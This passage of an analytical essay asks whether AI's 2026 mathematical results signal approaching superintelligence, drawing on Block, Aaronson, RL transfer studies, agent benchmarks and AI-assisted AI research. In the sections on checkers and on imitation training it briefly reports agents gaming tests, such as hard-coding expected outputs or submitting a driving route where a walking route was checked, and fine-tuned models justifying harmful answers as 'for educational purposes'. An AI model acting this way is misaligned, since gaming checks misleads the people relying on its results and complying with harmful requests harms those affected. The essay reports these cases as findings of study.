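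Time's *How Hard Is Chess* defends the habit of concluding that a task doesn't require a mind once a machine can do it. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but we conclude from calculators that it can be done without one. The essay draws the same conclusion about chess. This is reasonable for any one task. But if people reached the same conclusion about every task, a machine could outdo them at nearly all tasks, and so meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, while they still denied that it was intelligent.

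In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Such a program, he wrote in a passage Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Years after Deep Blue's victory, Hofstadter said in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?"

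This looks like a moved threshold. In 1979 Hofstadter thought only a general intelligence could play unbeatable chess, so he should have been greatly impressed when a machine beat the world champion. If people can drop each threshold as soon as a machine meets it, no achievement will ever count, which is Aaronson's complaint about the sceptics of 2006.

But Hofstadter may have found out that his threshold was wrong. He had made a factual claim about what chess requires, and anyone could check it by examining the machine. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, did this after the 1996 match and pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate is. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. Hofstadter could therefore keep his idea of general intelligence and give up only his belief that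 chess needs it. His "so what?" may not have been a retreat either, since he wanted AI to explain how people think, and Deep Blue didn't do that.

The wrong-threshold reading is more convincing for Deep Blue, because the evidence that the machine was narrow didn't depend on its win. Someone who wants to say the same about the Riemann proof needs similar evidence about Claude, which is harder to get because Claude can also explain checkmate and discuss poetry.

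Davis thought Hofstadter was also right in a deeper sense. Kasparov won the 1996 match because he could step back from the game, work out where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it. Davis argued that a reasoner with this power of abstraction can adapt and create in ways that one without it can't. He added that this would still be true even if a later program beat people, as one did the following year. This meant that the results of chess matches could no longer count for or against his view.

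Mathematicians now face the same question about their own subject. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Buckmaster wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) reject the comparison and deny that AI has really solved a mathematical problem. They think a solution must include a proof that people can understand and use. They compare OpenAI's result to "42", which a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

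Before 2026, almost no one would have doubted that a verified answer to a Millennium problem was a solution, so doubting it now can also look like moving the threshold. De Toffoli and Duede can point out, as Tao has, that nobody needed to spell out the distinction while people were writing the proofs. Settling what counts as a "solution" won't help anyone predict which problems the system could answer next.

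### Block's machine and Aaronson's reply

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument that it matters how a machine produces its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he asked readers to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because a person can type only so much in that time. A huge team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly and stores them all in a machine.

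Block imagines a machine that converses by searching a store of conversations. When someone types a sentence, it finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it repeats this after each answer. The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its replies as well as on whether they are sensible.

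Nobody could build this machine. Block mentions an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. There would then be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 such sentences, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that this doesn't matter because he is attacking a definition, which even an imaginary counterexample can refute.

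That is a fair reply, but it has little bearing on machines that exist. Aaronson discussed such tables in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations. A table that covered every exchange of 300 bits, or about 40 typed characters, would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. So a program of reasonable size that can hold the same conversations must be doing something other than looking up replies.

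Aaronson reports that several earlier writers took this "something" to be the ability to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason. To explain how such a compact program worked, they argued, we would have to suppose it had these abilities. He found the argument extremely interesting but declined to say whether the program would therefore have a mind. He concluded only that anyone who claims no computer could ever pass for a person in conversation has to argue about the memory and time it would need, since a big enough table could certainly pass.

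Even with billions of internal numbers, a language model is also far too small to store a reply to everything it might be asked, so by Aaronson's argument, stored answers can't fully explain what it does. A compact program must have some method of working out its answers, but that method may be good for only one kind of task. Stockfish, for example, is also compact, and it only plays chess.

Real systems can also mix memory with tricks. Block suggested combining a fairly small store of conversations with the methods of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program would pick out the word "father" and ask what else came to mind about him. Block thought the mixture might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening in long conversations. An observer couldn't tell from a good performance how much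 came from memory.

### Whether the explanation predicts failure

One way to judge a simple explanation of an AI's success is to ask which new problems the AI would fail to solve if the explanation were true. The more such failures it predicts, the more it should lower our estimate of the AI's ability.

In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each opponent's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. He seems brilliant, but any win on one board is a loss on the other, so he can never score more than one point out of two. Against a single opponent he would have no moves to copy. Block's conversation machine would also fail in the 61st minute, and it would contain nothing about events after its programmers had finished. In both cases the explanation greatly lowers our estimate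 of ability because it shows where the performance would fail.

The explanations for AI's mathematical results make different predictions:

| Explanation of a success | Where the system should fail |
|---|---|
| It found the answer in print | Problems that nobody has solved |
| It had seen the test questions | New questions of the same difficulty |
| It made many attempts and had a checker | Tasks where checking is slow, costly or unreliable |
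| An expert guided it | Similar problems without the expert |
| It is only computation | Nowhere in particular |

The last explanation is true of every computer program, so we can't use it to tell a good program from a bad one. "It only predicts the next word" has much the same weakness, since nobody has used it to work out which theorems a model will be unable to prove.

More specific descriptions can be very informative. Aaronson's 2011 paper considers programs that solve logic puzzles by trying out combinations. Suppose such a program has to decide whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. A person sees immediately that they can't, but the program tries one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Researchers have proved that large classes of these programs have no quick way to settle the question.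 People could therefore use the description "it just tries combinations" to predict a failure and then confirm it.

If AI succeeds by making many attempts and using a checker, it should do well wherever answers are easy to check and badly elsewhere. The evidence so far within mathematics suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Lean could check a proof of any of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, yet even the best model solved only two within the budget. A checker helps only if the model generates something worth checking. Bloom also told Physics World that AI seems much better at some types of mathematics than others. Lean applies the same rules of logic in every branch, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain the difference, though Lean's library covers some branches more fully.

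If AI's success depends mainly on answers being easy to check, progress should be much faster in programming than in biology. But Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes Alexandr Wang as saying that models will massively accelerate research in biology and economics. If he is right, progress in those fields should soon be rapid even where experiments are slow.

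This way of judging explanations can't settle Block's question of whether a machine thinks. If his machine talked to people for less than an hour, its method would never fail, and he would still say it had the intelligence of a toaster. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, disqualifies it from counting as a thinker. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so to judge whether a system is superintelligent, we mainly need to know how it will perform on tasks it hasn't yet attempted.

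### What the Erdős correction predicted

The October 2025 explanation that GPT-5 had found its ten solutions in print was correct, but some people drew much wider conclusions from it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, treated the episode as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". According to The Decoder, Terence Tao thought AI was most valuable for saving time on jobs such as literature searches, with isolated examples of progress on difficult questions.

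If models could only retrieve answers, they would fail on every problem that nobody had solved. At first, models did seem to be mostly retrieving answers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 on batches of Erdős problems. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333. A few hours later someone pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper, and Barreto said he had now made this mistake twice.

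By 4 January, less than three months after the correction, the two had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers are divisible by others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. Still, literature searches and easy problems explained most of AI's progress on the Erdős problems. Scientific American reported in February that AI had helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column since October, mostly through literature searches. Tao also warned that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

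The unit distance disproof in May didn't just repeat a published answer. It used tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Timothy Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". The disproof also gave other mathematicians something new to work with. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which implies that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. Their result is for real numbers, and the version for whole numbers is still open.

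The correction was a poor guide to 2026 because it accounted for ten answers without testing what GPT-5 could do on unsolved problems. When evidence turns out to be false, we should return to what we believed before we heard it. Olson went further and treated the mistake as evidence against progress. This had a little merit, since OpenAI would presumably have preferred to announce original solutions if GPT-5 had produced any. But that was evidence about one model in one month, and developers soon released better models.

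A model's failures can have simple explanations too. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they prompted it as if the problem were easier than it was. Anyone who used a more honest prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't do the mathematics. By August, Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, had stopped trying to solve them because AI had started to do so.

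### What a confirmed method does to the odds

An explanation can also leave an achievement completely intact and still make it weaker evidence that superintelligence is near. Write *H* for the hypothesis that it is near, *E* for the AI's proof and *M* for the method that produced it. The likelihood ratio for the proof and the method together is

$$\frac{P(E,M\mid H)}{P(E,M\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(M\mid E,H)}{P(M\mid E,\text{not }H)}$$

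The left factor is the ratio for the proof alone. The right factor is how often a successful AI would have used this method if superintelligence is near, divided by how often it would have otherwise.

In the earlier example, superintelligence was near in 90 of the 180 imaginary worlds that contained the proof. We might then learn that the AI needed a huge number of attempts and a checker. If a specialist needs these in nine out of ten successes, 81 of its 90 worlds remain. If a nearly superintelligent system needs them in only two out of ten, 18 of its 90 remain. The probability that superintelligence is near would then fall from 50% to 18 out of 99, or about 18%, even though the proof is still correct and AI still found it. If the proof had turned out to be false, the probability would have returned to its starting value of about 10%.

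The two in ten is only a guess, and the probability depends heavily on it. A company with a nearly superintelligent model might still run 10,000 agents at once, especially if it had heard that rivals were ahead, as OpenAI had. If it would do so in six successes out of ten, 54 of the 90 worlds remain and the probability is 40%. So the size of OpenAI's search weakens the evidence from Navier–Stokes less than it may seem to.

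Learning the method can also show that the original estimate of the specialist's chance was too low. Hofstadter would have given a pure chess program almost no chance of beating everyone until he saw how one could do it. Someone who gave the specialist a 0.1 chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis might raise that estimate once mathematicians understand the proof, which would make the proof weaker evidence. But they might lower the estimate if the proof turns out to have needed more originality than they had supposed.

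A sceptic who says that AI found the proof "only" by making many attempts and checking them has good reason to doubt that it can plan a wedding. But the same explanation can also be a reason for concern. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky also expects the methods to work wherever there is a definite test, so he fears they could be used to improve AI itself.

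## Whether mathematical ability carries over to other work

AI's success in mathematics could carry over to other work in two ways. Training on mathematics might make a model better at tasks it has never practised, or developers might use the same training method on other tasks, one after another. Yudkowsky's claim that AI can become very good at anything testable depends only on the second.

### How a checker trains a model

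A model trained on text can already write something that looks like a solution and is sometimes right. To train it with verifiable rewards, developers give it a problem with a known answer and have it make several attempts, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one and scores it 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make text like the successful attempts slightly more likely and text like the failed ones less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), learning from rewards instead of copying examples.

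Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used a common version that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, and *A*ᵢ is how strongly the software pushes the model towards that attempt, or away from it if *A*ᵢ is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. Mathematics has plenty of these at every level, from school exercises to Olympiad questions.

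The model can learn without being shown worked solutions. The training software can't identify which steps helped, so it rewards every word of a successful attempt equally, including the detours. Over many problems, useful steps appear in successful attempts more often than useless ones, so the model becomes more likely to produce them. A right answer reached by bad reasoning also gets the full reward, unless the model has to write a proof that Lean can check.

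Cheng and colleagues ran 200 rounds of training, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems in each round, which produced about 1.6 million solutions to mark. A computer can check that many numerical answers against an answer key at almost no cost, but paying experts to read that many business plans would be prohibitively expensive.

### Which other work has a checker

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, programming, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields where a program can check the answer. For programming, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. Parts of computer security also qualify, because developers can hide a file in a practice network and test whether an agent can read it. Defending a network is harder to score, since a network that nobody has broken into may still be vulnerable. Some AI research can also be checked by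 a program, such as work on making training faster.

A check is only useful if passing it means the work is good. A model that has to pass three tests could write a program that recognises those three inputs and prints the expected outputs. A checker can also leave out most of what people care about. For example, code that passes every test may still be impossible for anyone else to maintain. The guide omits this second problem and treats exploits like the first as the method's only way of failing.

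People can build automatic checks for office work, but doing so is expensive. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents use a computer, researchers at XLANG Lab and their collaborators wrote 108 tasks, such as submitting an expenses claim. They built working copies of 31 web services, including email and banking, and wrote an average of 27 checks per task. They then looked for ways an agent could cheat. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the software checks only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. Whether a type of work has a checker therefore depends partly on money, and companies have a lot of it. But 108 tasks are very few compared with the tens of thousands of mathematics problems that researchers can download.

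When nobody can write an automatic test for an AI's answers, developers often use a reward model, a second AI model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. It can score any kind of answer, but the score reflects how good the answer looks to people. For example, a reward model could learn which wedding plans appeal to people, but its scores wouldn't reflect whether the caterer turned up.

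### What correlated scores show

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability *C*, and that each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It then chooses these numbers so that the formula comes as close as possible to the real scores:

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

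A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Describing each model's ability with one number works fairly well because a model that beats others on one test usually beats them on most. Someone who learns only that a new model is exceptional at mathematics should therefore expect it to be better than older models at programming and science too.

When a newer model is better at both mathematics and other work, the mathematics may not have caused the other improvement. Newer models tend to be larger, to have learned from more text and to have had more training of every kind, so their scores would rise together even if practising mathematics helped with nothing except mathematics. Similarly, schoolchildren with larger shoes tend to know more words because shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age.

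The index also covers a limited range of work, because people who design tests prefer tasks that a computer can mark. A common factor among such tests may not extend to work that is hard to mark. Even on these tests, a single score doesn't capture all the differences between models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that, after allowing for general ability, the Claude models of that time were relatively strong at agent tasks but relatively weak at mathematics and images. A model's skill at mathematics can therefore differ somewhat from its skill at getting things done on a computer.

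### Training on mathematics and testing on other work

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models and found that most had become good at mathematics without improving much elsewhere. The models differed in too many ways for the researchers to tell why. To find out what effect mathematics training has, they then gave it to a model and compared the model's other abilities before and after.

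For their experiment, Huan and colleagues started with two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained both on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions from a larger model, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other learned by reinforcement learning and got only a score for its final answers. These are some of the results, in per cent:

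| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy trained with RL also improved on everything else in the table, while the copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues concluded that the training method largely determines whether mathematical skill carries over.

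The paper's summary figure makes the transfer look larger than most of the individual scores do. It is the average relative improvement on other tests divided by the average relative improvement in mathematics, which gives RL about 80% on other kinds of reasoning. Most of that comes from the planning test, where the score rose by more than 500% from a very low start. Scores on the other three reasoning tests rose by between 7% and 37%. Without the planning test, the figure would be about 15%.

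A very low starting score may also have little to do with ability. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older Qwen model, before training, scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that mostly offers ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. RL on mathematics raised the score to 45.7%, while a model that had learned by imitation scored 1.1%. Ignorance alone doesn't make a model do that much worse than guessing, so it probably failed to give its answers in a form that the marking program could read. Some of what looks like transfer or forgetting is therefore a change in how well the model presents its answers.

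Later experiments have also weakened the conclusion about imitation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the short training that Huan and colleagues had used and found the same weak transfer. When they extended the training from one pass through the solutions to eight, scores in other fields often fell at first but then recovered and ended higher than they had started. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and science from 44.1% to 63.3%. The training also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests. Its reasoning would include justifications for answering, such as that the request was "for educational purposes".

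Hou and colleagues noticed that the usual comparison between reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation is unfair. In their set-up, RL makes eight attempts at each problem, whereas a model trained by imitation usually sees one correct solution. When they gave the imitation model as many solutions as RL had produced attempts, about 138,000, it did as well as RL on tests outside mathematics. With the best mixture of solutions, it did better, but 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so most of the search for solutions still depended on RL. The larger collection also included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which the imitation model then used on other tests. RL's apparent advantage may therefore come mainly from the number and variety of solutions it tries.

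Both methods work better on some models than on others. Cheng and colleagues used the mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' study to train a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. RL made both better at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions, so that model may have had less to gain from learning how to present an answer.

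### What carries over

Ren and colleagues also trained a model only on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The model's scores rose from 14.7% to 41.7% in competition mathematics, from 44.1% to 53.0% in science, and from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming. The game teaches no chemistry or programming, so the model seems to have picked up a way of working, such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails. Weaker models trained on the same kind of solution mostly copied its length.

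To examine how RL changes a model's approach, Cheng and colleagues asked the Qwen model 240 questions, 16 times each, before and after mathematics training, and grouped the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 answers to that question. In one programming task, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used a much faster search. The original might also have found that search in a thousand attempts, so this result doesn't show that RL taught the model a new method.

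One explanation is that reinforcement learning (RL) mostly changes which methods a model tends to choose. This helps with other work that needs the same methods and hurts work that needs methods the model now rarely uses. It would account for some odd results in *When Domains Interact* (2026), where training on mathematics before science helped with science, but training on science made a model worse at logic whether it came before or after the logic training. It also fits *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), which found that RL on mathematics mostly preserved a model's other skills but improved them only a little.

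Transfer is weaker still where there is no right answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems and had its answers checked. Another held open-ended conversations, which a reward model scored:

| Test | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Conversation with a reward model |
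|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training greatly improved programming, although the problems contained almost no code. It helped with open-ended requests too, but less than half as much as conversation did. (An AI judge did the scoring for those requests, so the last row shows what another model preferred.)

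The first row is more surprising, because practising conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did. Most of the improvement therefore probably did not come from the subject itself. Both kinds of training may have drawn out abilities that the model had already gained from reading, in which case practising mathematics is one of several ways to draw them out.

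All these experiments used fairly small models, while the most capable models get far more training, on mathematics, code and conversation together. To learn how much the mathematics contributes, a company would have to train a second large model without it, which would be very expensive. Also, the version of Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis is available only inside Anthropic, so outsiders can't test what else it does well.

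### Computer use and paid work

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result of any released model on *OSWorld 2.0*, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, but those tasks take a person about two minutes, while the OSWorld 2.0 tasks take a median of 1.6 hours.

The agents failed by forgetting conditions in the instructions, missing an email that arrived halfway through, and guessing when they could have asked the user. They rarely failed because they couldn't click a button or write code. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. This is a strange weakness in models that do so well at proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. But Lean reports a wrong step immediately, and an expenses system has no similar check to catch an agent claiming the wrong amount.

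Small mistakes add up over long tasks. An agent that passed each of 27 independent checks 97% of the time would pass all of them only 44% of the time. This is why *OSWorld 2.0* has two kinds of score. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports the share of tasks in which every check passed, while companies often report a partial score, the average share of checks passed. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6%. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was already 54.8%.

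Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a page that collects published results, had these newer figures for full completion by late November:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | The benchmark's makers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | Meta, the model's maker |
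| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | Anthropic, the model's maker |

Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the marking for its own run, so its 41.7% isn't comparable with the other figures. Even without that score, the best result rose by about half in a few months. Agents still failed roughly two-thirds of the tasks, but sceptics may not be able to rely on that failure for long.

Older tests can hide such weaknesses. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) describes a test that checks more than 2,800 intermediate goals in over 300 tasks instead of only the final result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. A week after the Riemann proof, another group released a test of long tasks on phones, computers and the web. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents were still well behind people.

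The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to a job. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 each. A project counts as automated only if people judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional produced, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

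The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that by July 2026 the best agent had succeeded on 16% of the projects, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. That figure predates Navier–Stokes and the Riemann proof, so the current one may well be higher. But even success on every project wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether, because the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). In a real job, someone has to find out what the client wants, often several times.

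The companies' own figures also show steady improvement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, three days before the Riemann announcement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. It answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts. It got each of the others wrong at least once, so someone who asked only once might have got a wrong answer.

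### Persuasion

Persuasion has no equivalent of a proof checker, yet AI already seems to be better at it than experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI changed people's minds more than the debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as the fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

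This counts against the idea that AI can excel only in closed, formal fields. Work unlike mathematics can also be tested. Researchers can, for example, count donations or ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Such tests are slower than checking mathematical answers, but a reward model can stand in for some of them during training. But the result doesn't show that mathematical skill carried over, because a model could become persuasive by reading an enormous amount of argument and learning which answers people prefer, without learning any mathematics.

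### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky's claim matters most for AI research, because better models could help build still better ones. Understanding AI suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve models, so faster progress may follow, though it adds that nobody knows. Some of the work is mathematical, such as finding a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, and a computer can check the answer. Other questions, such as which data will make a model more reliable, require experiments.

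In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the resulting papers and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released better models since. Still, the agents managed the engineering, which has clear tests, and failed at the part of research that depends on judgement, as one would expect if the training method explains what models are good at.

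Anthropic's own measurements look more impressive. The company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. Nobody outside the company has checked the figure.

In a system card published in September (a document on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress due to AI. That is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, and some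 of what it leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Even doubling the speed of research wouldn't necessarily start a runaway process. If the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research twice as fast but leaves problems that are 1.5 times as hard, the following generations would take 9 months, then 6.75, and so on. All of them, including the first, would fit into four years unless something else ran short. If the problems became 2.5 times as hard each time, the generations would take 12, 15 and then almost 19 months, and progress would slow even though AI was doing more and more of the research.

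Nobody has measured these two rates well enough to say which case is closer to reality. Slow, expensive experiments also limit the pace of AI research, however quickly Claude writes the code for them.
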